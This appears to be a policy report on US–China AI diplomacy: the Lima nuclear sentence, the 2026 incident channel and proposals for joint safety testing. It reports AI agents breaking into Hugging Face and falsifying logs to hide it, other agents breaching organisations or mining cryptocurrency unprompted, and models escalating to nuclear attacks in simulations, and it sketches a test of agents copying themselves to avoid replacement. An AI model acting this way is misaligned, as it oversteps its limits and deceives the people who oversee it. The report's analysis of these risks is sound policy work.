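The Lima sentence does not mention AI, although it comes straight after remarks about AI in all three accounts. Read literally, it rules out any automatic launch, however simple the machine. But it would arguably allow even Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s in case an American strike killed its leaders, because officers would have made the final decision to launch. If the leaders had switched Perimeter on, then lost contact with their forces while sensors detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could have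 ordered a retaliatory launch.

A leader's decision is also only one step in a long process. Sensors detect objects, software classifies them, and staff judge whether an attack is under way. Planners then offer the leader a choice of targets, and crews carry out the order. The Western promise of 2022 covered "informing and executing" the decision as well as making it, but the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The headline *China says no to AI-powered nukes* is therefore misleading, because a government could use AI at every other step and still keep to the Lima sentence.

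Early warning shows why the other steps matter. Suppose an AI system never misses a real attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If real attacks come on one day in a million, about 99 of 100 alarms will be false. But a president with ten minutes to decide may have heard only that the system is right on 99.99% of days. In 1983 Petrov distrusted his computer partly because it reported so few missiles. An officer might find it harder to doubt a newer system that had been right for 20 years.

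Targeting and advice raise similar problems. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, describes simulations in which language models acted as the leaders of invented countries. All five models sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose nuclear attacks. The models are now old, and the simulations had no real stakes. But a leader who followed similar advice from a model would still be in full control of the decision in the Lima sense.

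General Anthony Cotton, then commander of US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military effects of AI depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do. On this view, the more likely danger is that people in a headquarters gradually stop checking the software's output, and a rule about who makes the final decision does little to prevent that.

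Neither government has offered a way to check that the other is keeping its word, and devising one would be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but human control depends on procedures and software, which a government could change soon after the inspectors left. To prove that no computer could launch its missiles, a government would have to show a rival how its launch orders work, and the rival might learn how to block or forge them.

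The lack of verification matters less here than for most promises, because leaders have little reason to cheat. A president who let a computer decide on nuclear war would be giving up his own power. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they could respond, the fear that led to Perimeter. The Pentagon believes that China is preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles land. If that is right, Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide, and the quality of their warning software would matter much more.

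### A different danger from an escaped AI

Putting an AI system in charge of launching missiles is dangerous even if the system is perfectly obedient, because it may not be fit to make that decision. Even a crude program could cause a catastrophe this way. In the loss of control that Bengio and Hinton fear, a very capable system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. A company could lose control of such a system in a commercial data centre even if both governments kept every nuclear decision in human hands.

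The two dangers can overlap. An escaped AI system might break into a warning network or deceive the officers who rely on it. If commanders always accepted a machine's advice, that would also be passive loss of control. But the two dangers mostly need different remedies. A government can keep people in the launch procedure without giving up much, but it may have to stop a valuable training run to avoid losing control of a frontier model.

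Sullivan presented Lima as a first step towards cooperation between the two countries on nuclear risk and AI safety, saying that "you need to start somewhere". He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces", though he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI.

The negotiators found that they could agree on a sentence about machines and publish it in both capitals, and officials can reuse the phrase "human control". The two governments could also extend the promise gradually, for example to warning software. To do that, they would have to discuss how AI systems fail and how far anyone can trust tests of them, which is close to the discussion they would need about frontier models. Perry World House thinks the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons may offer more room for agreement than other areas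 of either subject. Because much of the technology is commercial, some of the standards and testing practices are already public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes.

The main objection is that the reasons for restraint differ in the two cases. Leaders have their own reasons to keep control of nuclear launches, whatever their rivals do, so neither Biden nor Xi had to trust the other. A government that had no fear of losing control of a frontier model would therefore have endorsed the Lima sentence just as readily. In the race for advanced AI, a government that holds back may lose if its rival doesn't. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, says in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that trust is very low and that there is little incentive to accept limits on one's own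 capabilities without believing that the competitor will accept them too.

An easy agreement can also take the place of a difficult one. The 1963 test ban, for instance, left underground nuclear tests legal. The Lima statement probably made later talks on AI slightly easier to begin, but it gave each government almost no evidence about whether the other feared losing control of AI built in its own laboratories.

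### After Biden

A reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether Trump, who had just won the presidential election, would carry out the agreement. Sullivan said he had received no assurances.

The United States adopted its rules on human control of nuclear weapons independently of the agreement. Three weeks before Lima, the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security that forbade agencies to remove humans from actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A later president can change this framework. In December 2024 Congress passed a defence law that made it American policy not to let AI undermine nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's order to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The House of Representatives had passed its version of the law in June, before the agreement. The policy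 statement carries no penalties. A 2023 bill to ban spending on nuclear launches by AI without meaningful human control never became law.

The Trump administration seems to have neither repeated nor rejected the Lima sentence. Perry World House wrote in November 2026 that governments find it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons on its own but "have not yet made formal commitments" against one. It evidently does not count the Lima readouts as such a commitment. In February 2026 the United States and China both declined to endorse the declaration of another conference on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain.

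Chinese officials have also called for human control of AI in general. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI should always remain under human control, and Xi said something similar at the White House a year later. These statements are poor evidence that the Lima meeting changed Chinese thinking, because China's UN ambassador had already used such language at the Security Council in July 2023, before the Woodside summit.

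### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent gave CNBC three versions of what they had agreed. He said that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes all three.

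These three rules differ in scope. The broadest would apply when a single drone chooses a target. The narrowest would apply only to the start of a large operation, so a general could order an invasion and leave the rest to machines. Bessent did not define "major", and "involved" is weaker than "control". For example, the American navy's Phalanx gun can find and shoot down incoming missiles by itself once a sailor has set it to automatic, and it is unclear whether that sailor is involved in the decision to fire. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always mean that a person approves each attack. If Trump and Xi agreed to the broadest version, the Pentagon may have to change its rules.

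Chinese accounts of the meeting differ. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His proposal would cover a frontier model in a laboratory, which Bessent's rules would not, but it contains no specific rule for military decisions.

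Bessent also made a point of saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that the United States "must stay ahead" and that Chinese models are dangerous. A Chinese official who heard this would have little reason to think that Washington now feared losing control of its own models. Seven weeks earlier, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could keep humans involved in its decisions, but its creation hardly suggests that Washington is becoming more cautious about military AI.

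Neither government seems to have confirmed Bessent's account by the end of November. At a press conference on the same day, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Frudd reported that the White House had not answered a request for more information, and VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. Beijing does not appear to have denied Bessent's account either. Chinese officials may accept what he said, or they may see no point in embarrassing the American who leads the talks with them.

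If the two governments had published a sentence like the one from Lima, they could still argue about what it means, but not about whether both of them accepted it. Without such a sentence, the supposed agreement could make them more suspicious of each other than if their leaders had never discussed the subject. If American officers discovered next year that Chinese drones were choosing their own targets during an exercise near Taiwan, Americans who took Bessent at his word might conclude that Xi had broken a promise to their president. Chinese officials might sincerely believe that he never made it, and see the accusation as a pretext. Khrushchev and Kennedy had a milder dispute of this kind over how many inspections an American ambassador had mentioned.

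Trump and Xi probably could have agreed on a common text in Shenzhen. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent talked about "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" nine days before the meeting. Xi said something very close to this. On the day of their meeting, Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Putin that repeated the 1985 sentence on nuclear war, but none of the four points that Ozimek describes concerns AI. Trump and Xi would have given up almost nothing by adding the Lima sentence, and it might have brought in Russia, which had not matched the Western promise when Dean asked it to in 2024.

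## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the US–China dialogue

By the time Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, AI agents had broken into real computer systems. The two governments had also held a round of talks on AI and agreed to warn each other of serious accidents. The break-ins gave both governments something specific to fear, and each had a chance during the talks to find out whether the other shared that fear.

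### Break-ins by AI agents

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers worldwide. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents got into the company's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. METR later reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

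The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal that is part of the country's Medicare scheme. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September.

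None of these cases seems to have been a loss of control in the strict sense, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely expensive. But they provide better evidence than laboratory experiments do that agents can go beyond the limits their developers set, and that a developer may take days or months to notice or tell anyone.

The disclosures were public events in the technical sense, but the break-ins were not, since hardly anyone saw them at first. Once OpenAI's report was out, officials in Washington and Beijing had little reason to think the other side had missed it, especially as Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face. It became common knowledge that hundreds of an American company's agents had attacked an outside target and that the company had taken about a week to find out.

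How each government interpreted the attack on Hugging Face did not become common knowledge. One official could see it as a fault that better isolation would fix, and another could see it as the first sign of something worse. A Chinese official might also see it as American carelessness or an impressive American cyberweapon. Radioactive material from Chernobyl endangered the countries that detected it, but the attack did China no obvious harm, so Beijing's reaction would reveal less about its fears.

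Hugging Face was also an outsider with its own reasons to disclose the incident. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's computers, OpenAI could have kept quiet. The known incidents are therefore probably unrepresentative, and the missing ones likely stayed inside a laboratory.

Known Chinese cases are fewer and smaller. In a technical paper released at the end of 2025, researchers working with the Chinese company Alibaba described an agent called ROME that had mined cryptocurrency during its training without being told to. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer accidents because they run fewer agents. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the United States installed about 72% of the world's new computing capacity for AI between 2022 and June 2026, and China about 10%, according to Hoje Macau's *IA* (2026). Alternatively, Chinese laboratories may have had accidents and not reported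 them. American officials cannot tell which explanation is correct, and Chinese officials who hear mostly about OpenAI and Anthropic could conclude that escaping agents are an American problem.

Neither government's public remarks make clear what it thought of the incidents. In September, after the reports on Hugging Face had come out, Trump still called the idea of a robot takeover a hoax. That month the Chinese foreign ministry called for safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control, but it was answering a question about AI researchers' warnings. The incident channel may be the most informative official response, because it would be pointless if neither government expected serious accidents.

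### From the Beijing summit to the first talks

The United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, so it cannot be the reason they agreed to talk, though it may have added urgency.

Chow reports that former American officials also thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend whether or not they fear losing control of AI, but it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say as little as possible.

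At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control. He also said that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not one country's solo performance, and urged countries to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above that of others. Chinese officials often use the phrase about stretching national security to criticise American limits on technology exports, so an American listener could hear the whole speech as an argument for lifting those limits. Hoje Macau reports that representatives of 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, at the same conference.

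Beijing said little in public before the first talks. On 7 September Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI. Bessent was more open. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 16 September that he said the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks". The word "shared" suggests a danger to both countries, not only each side's fear of the other's dominance.

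Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, during the eighth round of negotiations on trade. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. (American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, but outside that mechanism.)

Bessent called the weekend's meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026). The Chinese side described the economic consultations as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Neither phrase reveals what Bessent and He told each other about the danger. If each said that his own country's officials feared losing control of a model, each delegation now knows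 something important about the other, but nobody outside the talks can check whether this happened.

Putting AI under the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng and Scott Bessent meet often, report to leaders who trust them and can put a vague understanding into writing. But a quarrel over tariffs can now disrupt the AI talks too, much as American arms sales to Taiwan led Beijing to suspend nuclear talks in 2024. Neither man runs an agency that inspects AI laboratories or could order them to stop training a model.

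### One agreement in two vocabularies

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last night, the White House released a fact sheet on the results. Berkowitz (2026) quotes it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *Urgent* (2026).

| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
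| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI)" |
| What they cover | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Accidents | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |

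The two versions are nearly interchangeable except for the name of the technology. Both governments accepted talks on AI risks and a channel for incidents, and this is common knowledge between them. That is more than they have achieved on military AI, where only Bessent has described an agreement. But the shared wording is very general. "Risks" could mean fraud or unemployment as easily as an AI system that nobody can stop, and none of the shared phrases mentions control.

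Trump wrote on social media that Xi, like almost everyone else, "seemed to like" the change of name to "super intelligence". Asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry did not adopt the term. It said that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording", and that everyone could discuss the matter further as the technology developed. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* notes that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account.

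The two names could cause confusion. Researchers usually keep "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, the kind many of them fear losing control of. The Trump administration uses it for all AI, including today's chatbots. When Trump says nobody should stifle super intelligence, a Chinese analyst cannot tell whether he is rejecting rules for chatbots or limits on machines that might escape human control. A government that wanted to avoid giving notice of an accident with an ordinary agent could argue that it was not an "SI incident", although the Chinese wording would make that argument hard to defend.

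Some observers were unsure whether there was an agreement at all. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), analysts at the Institute for Security and Technology, wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. They argued that the two governments needed a habit of talking before a crisis came. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs but reported that analysts valued the new working groups because these could keep disputes from escalating.

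In Beijing on 28 September, a foreign journalist asked whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The journalist said China had long favoured a broad approach involving many countries, with ethical rules and procedures to keep AI under human control, while Washington preferred a narrow one, limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The new arrangement, the journalist said, looked more like the American approach. Guo Jiakun, the spokesman for the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. He said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, but did not say whether it had made any concessions.

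If the journalist was right, Beijing's acceptance of the channel is modest evidence of concern. A government interested only in appearing responsible, or in constraining Washington with general rules, would have had less reason to accept a narrow arrangement for accident warnings. But joining required little of Beijing, since neither side had yet promised to report anything in particular.

### November

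Trade was causing friction again by early November. In a video call on 6 November with Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, He expressed serious concern about recent American restrictions. Xinhua's account of the call does not mention AI.

Four days later Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue had begun "at President Trump's direction". He wanted it to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He added that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents.

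This was probably the fullest public American statement of the dialogue's purpose. In it, Bessent, who leads the talks, treated some dangers as common to both countries. But he did not say that an American laboratory might lose control of its own model, which is the belief Beijing would most need to know about. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that he also warned that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences.

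In a speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence and said that the United States was proud to lead the world in it. But he also said, "we have to watch it. We have to be careful", according to VOA. When Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Xi repeated his call to keep AI under human control, Rediff reports.

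Xi's language had been fairly constant since July, while Trump's had changed. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, but by 20 November he was announcing "joint guardrails" with China. Beijing could equally well attribute the change to growing concern, the midterm elections or a host's hospitality, because Trump gave no details that would show what he now feared.

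The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue's next round for 27 November and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still said only, in a caption, that the next round would take place that month. By 4 December neither government seems to have announced that the meeting had taken place.

The officials may have postponed the meeting, or met and agreed to say nothing about it. A private meeting can still create common knowledge among those who attend. Dobrynin had found McNamara more convincing in private than in front of an audience at Glassboro, and the same could be true of Bessent and He. But other officials and later administrations can't rely on a conversation they know nothing about. If the meeting didn't happen, the two governments have missed the first deadline they set themselves.

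### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel is an agreed way for one government to warn another of a serious accident. The Cold War hotline and the convention on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl served related purposes. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI, but it will need more than a communication line to work.

Governments can tell each other only about incidents they know of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both countries would first need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents at home. No American federal law appears to require this. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, normally within 15 days. Its law counts a loss of control only if it kills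 or injures someone, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether agents that falsified logs at Hugging Face would qualify. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws adds to the uncertainty.

Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. The rules would probably cover an incident in which an agent shut down a power company's computers, but they might not cover a model's escape from a test environment if it did no damage, even though the escape would be more relevant to loss of control.

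The governments also need a threshold for notifying each other. American analysts have suggested quite different thresholds to VOA. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She said both leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons.

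The choice of threshold would determine which of the 2026 incidents required a warning. Triolo's threshold would have required a warning to Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, even though American agents had attacked an American company. Chan's probably would not have, because the attack shut down nothing comparable to a hospital. The Australian breach would meet Triolo's threshold only if it also affected computers in the United States or China. A model caught sabotaging its monitor inside a laboratory would meet neither threshold, although many researchers would consider it the best warning of the three.

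After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, set out in more detail what the November round should cover (reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It asked the two sides to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a severe loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a government fails to report. Without reports, it argued, nobody would build up a record of cases or learn how the risks develop.

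The commentary mentions models that get out of control or escape. It also cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said that there had been little time in September and that the two countries planned to discuss specific issues in November. Somebody with access to the Chinese side evidently considered the fear of models escaping a suitable subject for talks with Washington, although the commentary is not an official proposal.

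The proposal may be ambitious partly because strict reporting would favour China. Most publicly known incidents involve American agents, so a duty to report every incident would require Washington to disclose more than Beijing. The proposal could still be sincere, but American officials would want to know whether Beijing would accept the same duty for accidents in its own military or state laboratories.

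The channel also needs staff to answer alerts. Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but as of 17 November public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. A treasury official could pass on a message but would struggle to judge whether a runaway agent was still copying itself.

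The two militaries are further along. They have written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and officers meet regularly to review how those rules are working. They met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Another group, on crisis communication, met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Officers have much less to work out in an emergency if they already know each other and have agreed what counts as a dangerous encounter.

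The hardest requirement is protecting secrets, because a useful warning reveals what the model can do. Beijing has also heard former American officials recommend the talks as a way to learn about Chinese vulnerabilities. Triolo told VOA that the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. The two governments have not published any rules for this.

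Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank by accident. Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack, but Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, because a government that had ordered one would say the same. The denial would be more convincing if it came before the bank noticed the break-in, because an attacker would be unlikely to reveal its own operation. That would require the American company behind the agent to notice the break-in first and tell its government at once. In July, OpenAI took about a week to identify its own agents, and did so after the victim had gone public.

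Regular reports of smaller accidents would help with this. A government that had already admitted several embarrassing failures would be more credible when it called the next one an accident. Because such admissions would be embarrassing, they would also be evidence that the government was concerned about the risk. But each government would probably prefer the other to start.

### Concern and competition

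Technology policy in November gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt that Washington's concern about AI risk was sincere. Udinmwen reports that the Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions to data centres outside China, where Chinese organisations had been able to rent computing power without buying the chips. In an interview, Bessent defended the limits by arguing that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Ten days earlier, he had spoken of AI's risks as shared by both countries.

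A government that restricts chip exports may still fear losing control of AI. In the coordination game, a state needs less certainty that its rival will hold back if it would lose less by holding back alone. A larger American lead would therefore make it easier for Washington to slow down but harder for Beijing, which would fall even further behind if it acted alone. The restrictions might also make Chinese officials less willing to believe that any American slowdown was meant to last.

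Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. According to VOA, he thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow. He still saw value in talks that helped both governments understand the risks.

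Chinese writers express a similar distrust. Tsinghua CISS referred to "strategic gamesmanship", while Yuyuan Tantian complained more mildly, insisting that China take a full part in discussing AI and that more countries have a say. If Chinese officials expect safety rules to become another way of holding China back, they may support the talks but resist every specific limit that comes out of them.

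The analysts still agree that talking is worthwhile but expect different things from it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that the realistic aim was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful, reporting that people on both sides were more optimistic about cooperation than they had been a few months earlier. One of them, California state senator Jerry McNerney, suggested that his state could build trust with China first if Washington moved too slowly.

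Bresnick's aim comes closest to what the governments lack, though it sounds the least ambitious. If each government told the other how likely it thought a loss of control was, and which accidents had shaped that view, both would learn what they now have to guess from speeches and chip rules. Each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's answer. An account of a real accident, with details an expert could check, would be harder to dismiss than another statement about human control.

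The legal scholar Gilad Abiri wrote in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments had agreed to talk about risks and should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Two weeks earlier, Bessent had put pre-release testing of models on his own list of subjects.

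## Proposals for joint testing by rival states

Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing methods. They could go further by each running the same test. Both would then have produced the same evidence about the danger, which would be harder to dismiss than a speech. Neither seems to have published a plan to do this, but institutes from countries on friendlier terms have already run three joint exercises, and researchers have studied which kinds of safety work rivals could share.

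### Exercises among friendly governments

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. China did not sign the Seoul summit agreement that led to the network and has never been a member.

American, British and Singaporean teams ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how they gave the same school maths problems to the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The model scored 96.4% in the American test but 89.9% in the Singaporean one. When the teams compared their code and logs, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's working and extracted its answers in different ways. The corrected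 Singaporean score was 96.2%. On a reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions for the model, and its scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7.

Friendly teams could settle the first discrepancy by showing each other their code. If a Chinese and an American team had reported the same two scores without sharing their code, each might have suspected the other of cheating, much as the seismologists did in 1959.

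The second exercise, in early 2025, tested how well models followed safety rules in different languages (Australian government, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third tested AI agents, and one part gave them tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks asked directly for something harmful, while others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the better of two agents passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the other about 23%. The failure rates somewhat overstate the danger, because an agent could also fail by refusing or botching a harmless job.

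The other part of the third exercise tested hacking skills. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that agents ran into faults in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the agents' abilities. None of the three exercises tested for loss of control. The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises do not include the United States.

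In December 2025 the members renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the pace of AI development and still lists the United States as a member. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, wrote that its AI testing centre, CAISI, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Dropping "safety" from the name fits the US administration's dislike of the word, but it is weak evidence of what any member believes, since the testing continues.

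China's nearest equivalent to a member institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links existing institutions, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. American testers would probably work with one of those institutions.

### What rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways joint safety work could harm a participant. The work could make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal other national secrets or give the rival a chance to do damage. The paper then examines four kinds of work for these risks.

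| Kind of work | Example | A risk for the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors see a data centre's security |
| Shared protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the rules to suit its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing cluster | A partner uses it to develop dangerous systems |
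| Evaluations | Testing a model together | A partner learns how to get more out of its own models |

Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and shared protocols to be the less challenging areas. A verification tool can confirm a claim a government has already made, and a protocol mostly records what both sides know. Evaluations are riskier because testers look for the best performance they can get from a model. The instruction to "think step by step", for example, improved models' scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. Joint testing may also require giving a rival privileged access to the model.

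These are reasoned judgements about risk, and the paper did not compare the benefits of each area. Several of the researchers also belong to organisations that promote such cooperation, including the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. But their distinction is useful for designing a test. If each government tests its own models, neither has to give the other access to them. The two governments would then mainly share a protocol, with some verification.

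In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed, then graded how far the two countries' views overlapped. The overlap was strong on making AI reliable and telling users how it works, but only moderate on testing models and on dangerous capabilities. Both countries wanted tests before release, but they tested for different things. CAICT's safety benchmark, for instance, treated hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while American testers were more interested in whether a model made it easier to build a weapon.

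Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss which dangers to test for and which results should count as red lines. They also suggest keeping these talks separate from work on standards for ordinary commercial products, which is less sensitive.

The study found some concern in China about AI replicating itself and evading human control, but much more discussion of both in the United States. That comparison is now out of date. The American evidence relied heavily on a Biden order that Trump has revoked, and the researchers collected their documents in April 2024, before China's standards committee listed self-copying and power seeking among AI's risks. More recently, Bessent has said the dialogue could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A test for that danger would fit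 the talks both governments have already accepted.

### Agreeing on a test

Suppose the two governments want to know whether their models would try to avoid being shut down. Their scientists give an agent an ordinary job, such as tidying a company's files, on a sealed network. As it works, it finds a message saying that a newer model will replace it that night, and a password that would let it copy itself to another computer. Nobody has told the agent to copy itself, and a run counts as a failure if it tries.

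Scientists from both countries would first run the test on two models that anyone can download, one from each country. Both sides would be measuring the same thing, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, so their results should roughly match. If they don't, the scientists can compare code and logs without exposing anything secret, before either government has a result to defend.

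In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the US laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) suggest bringing more technical experts and the US national laboratories into unofficial talks. These participants could design a joint test before officials had to approve it.

At this stage each side would learn a little about the danger from models that may be well behind its best, and something about the other's belief in that danger from the bargaining. A Chinese or American team that wanted a demanding test would seem more sincere, as Fedorov's team did at Geneva in 1958. But a government could steer the design towards tasks that its models already handle well, or withhold its most worrying scenarios. Letting each side write half the scenarios would help limit the steering but wouldn't prevent the withholding.

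### Running it at home

Each government then tests its own leading models, which teaches it the most about the danger. But a test with no failures can mislead. An agent that fails in 1% of runs has about a 13% chance of completing 200 runs without a failure. If a government secretly ran ten sets of 200 and reported only the best, it would have a 76% chance of finding at least one set with no failures.

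To make this harder, each side could first send the other a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code computed from the model's file that would change if anyone altered the file but doesn't reveal what the file contains. Each side would then contribute a random number, and the two numbers together would select the scenarios. A side that tried again with more favorable scenarios would be breaking the rules, and the records might reveal it. Observers from a third country, perhaps Singapore, could watch some of the runs to make it riskier to invent records.

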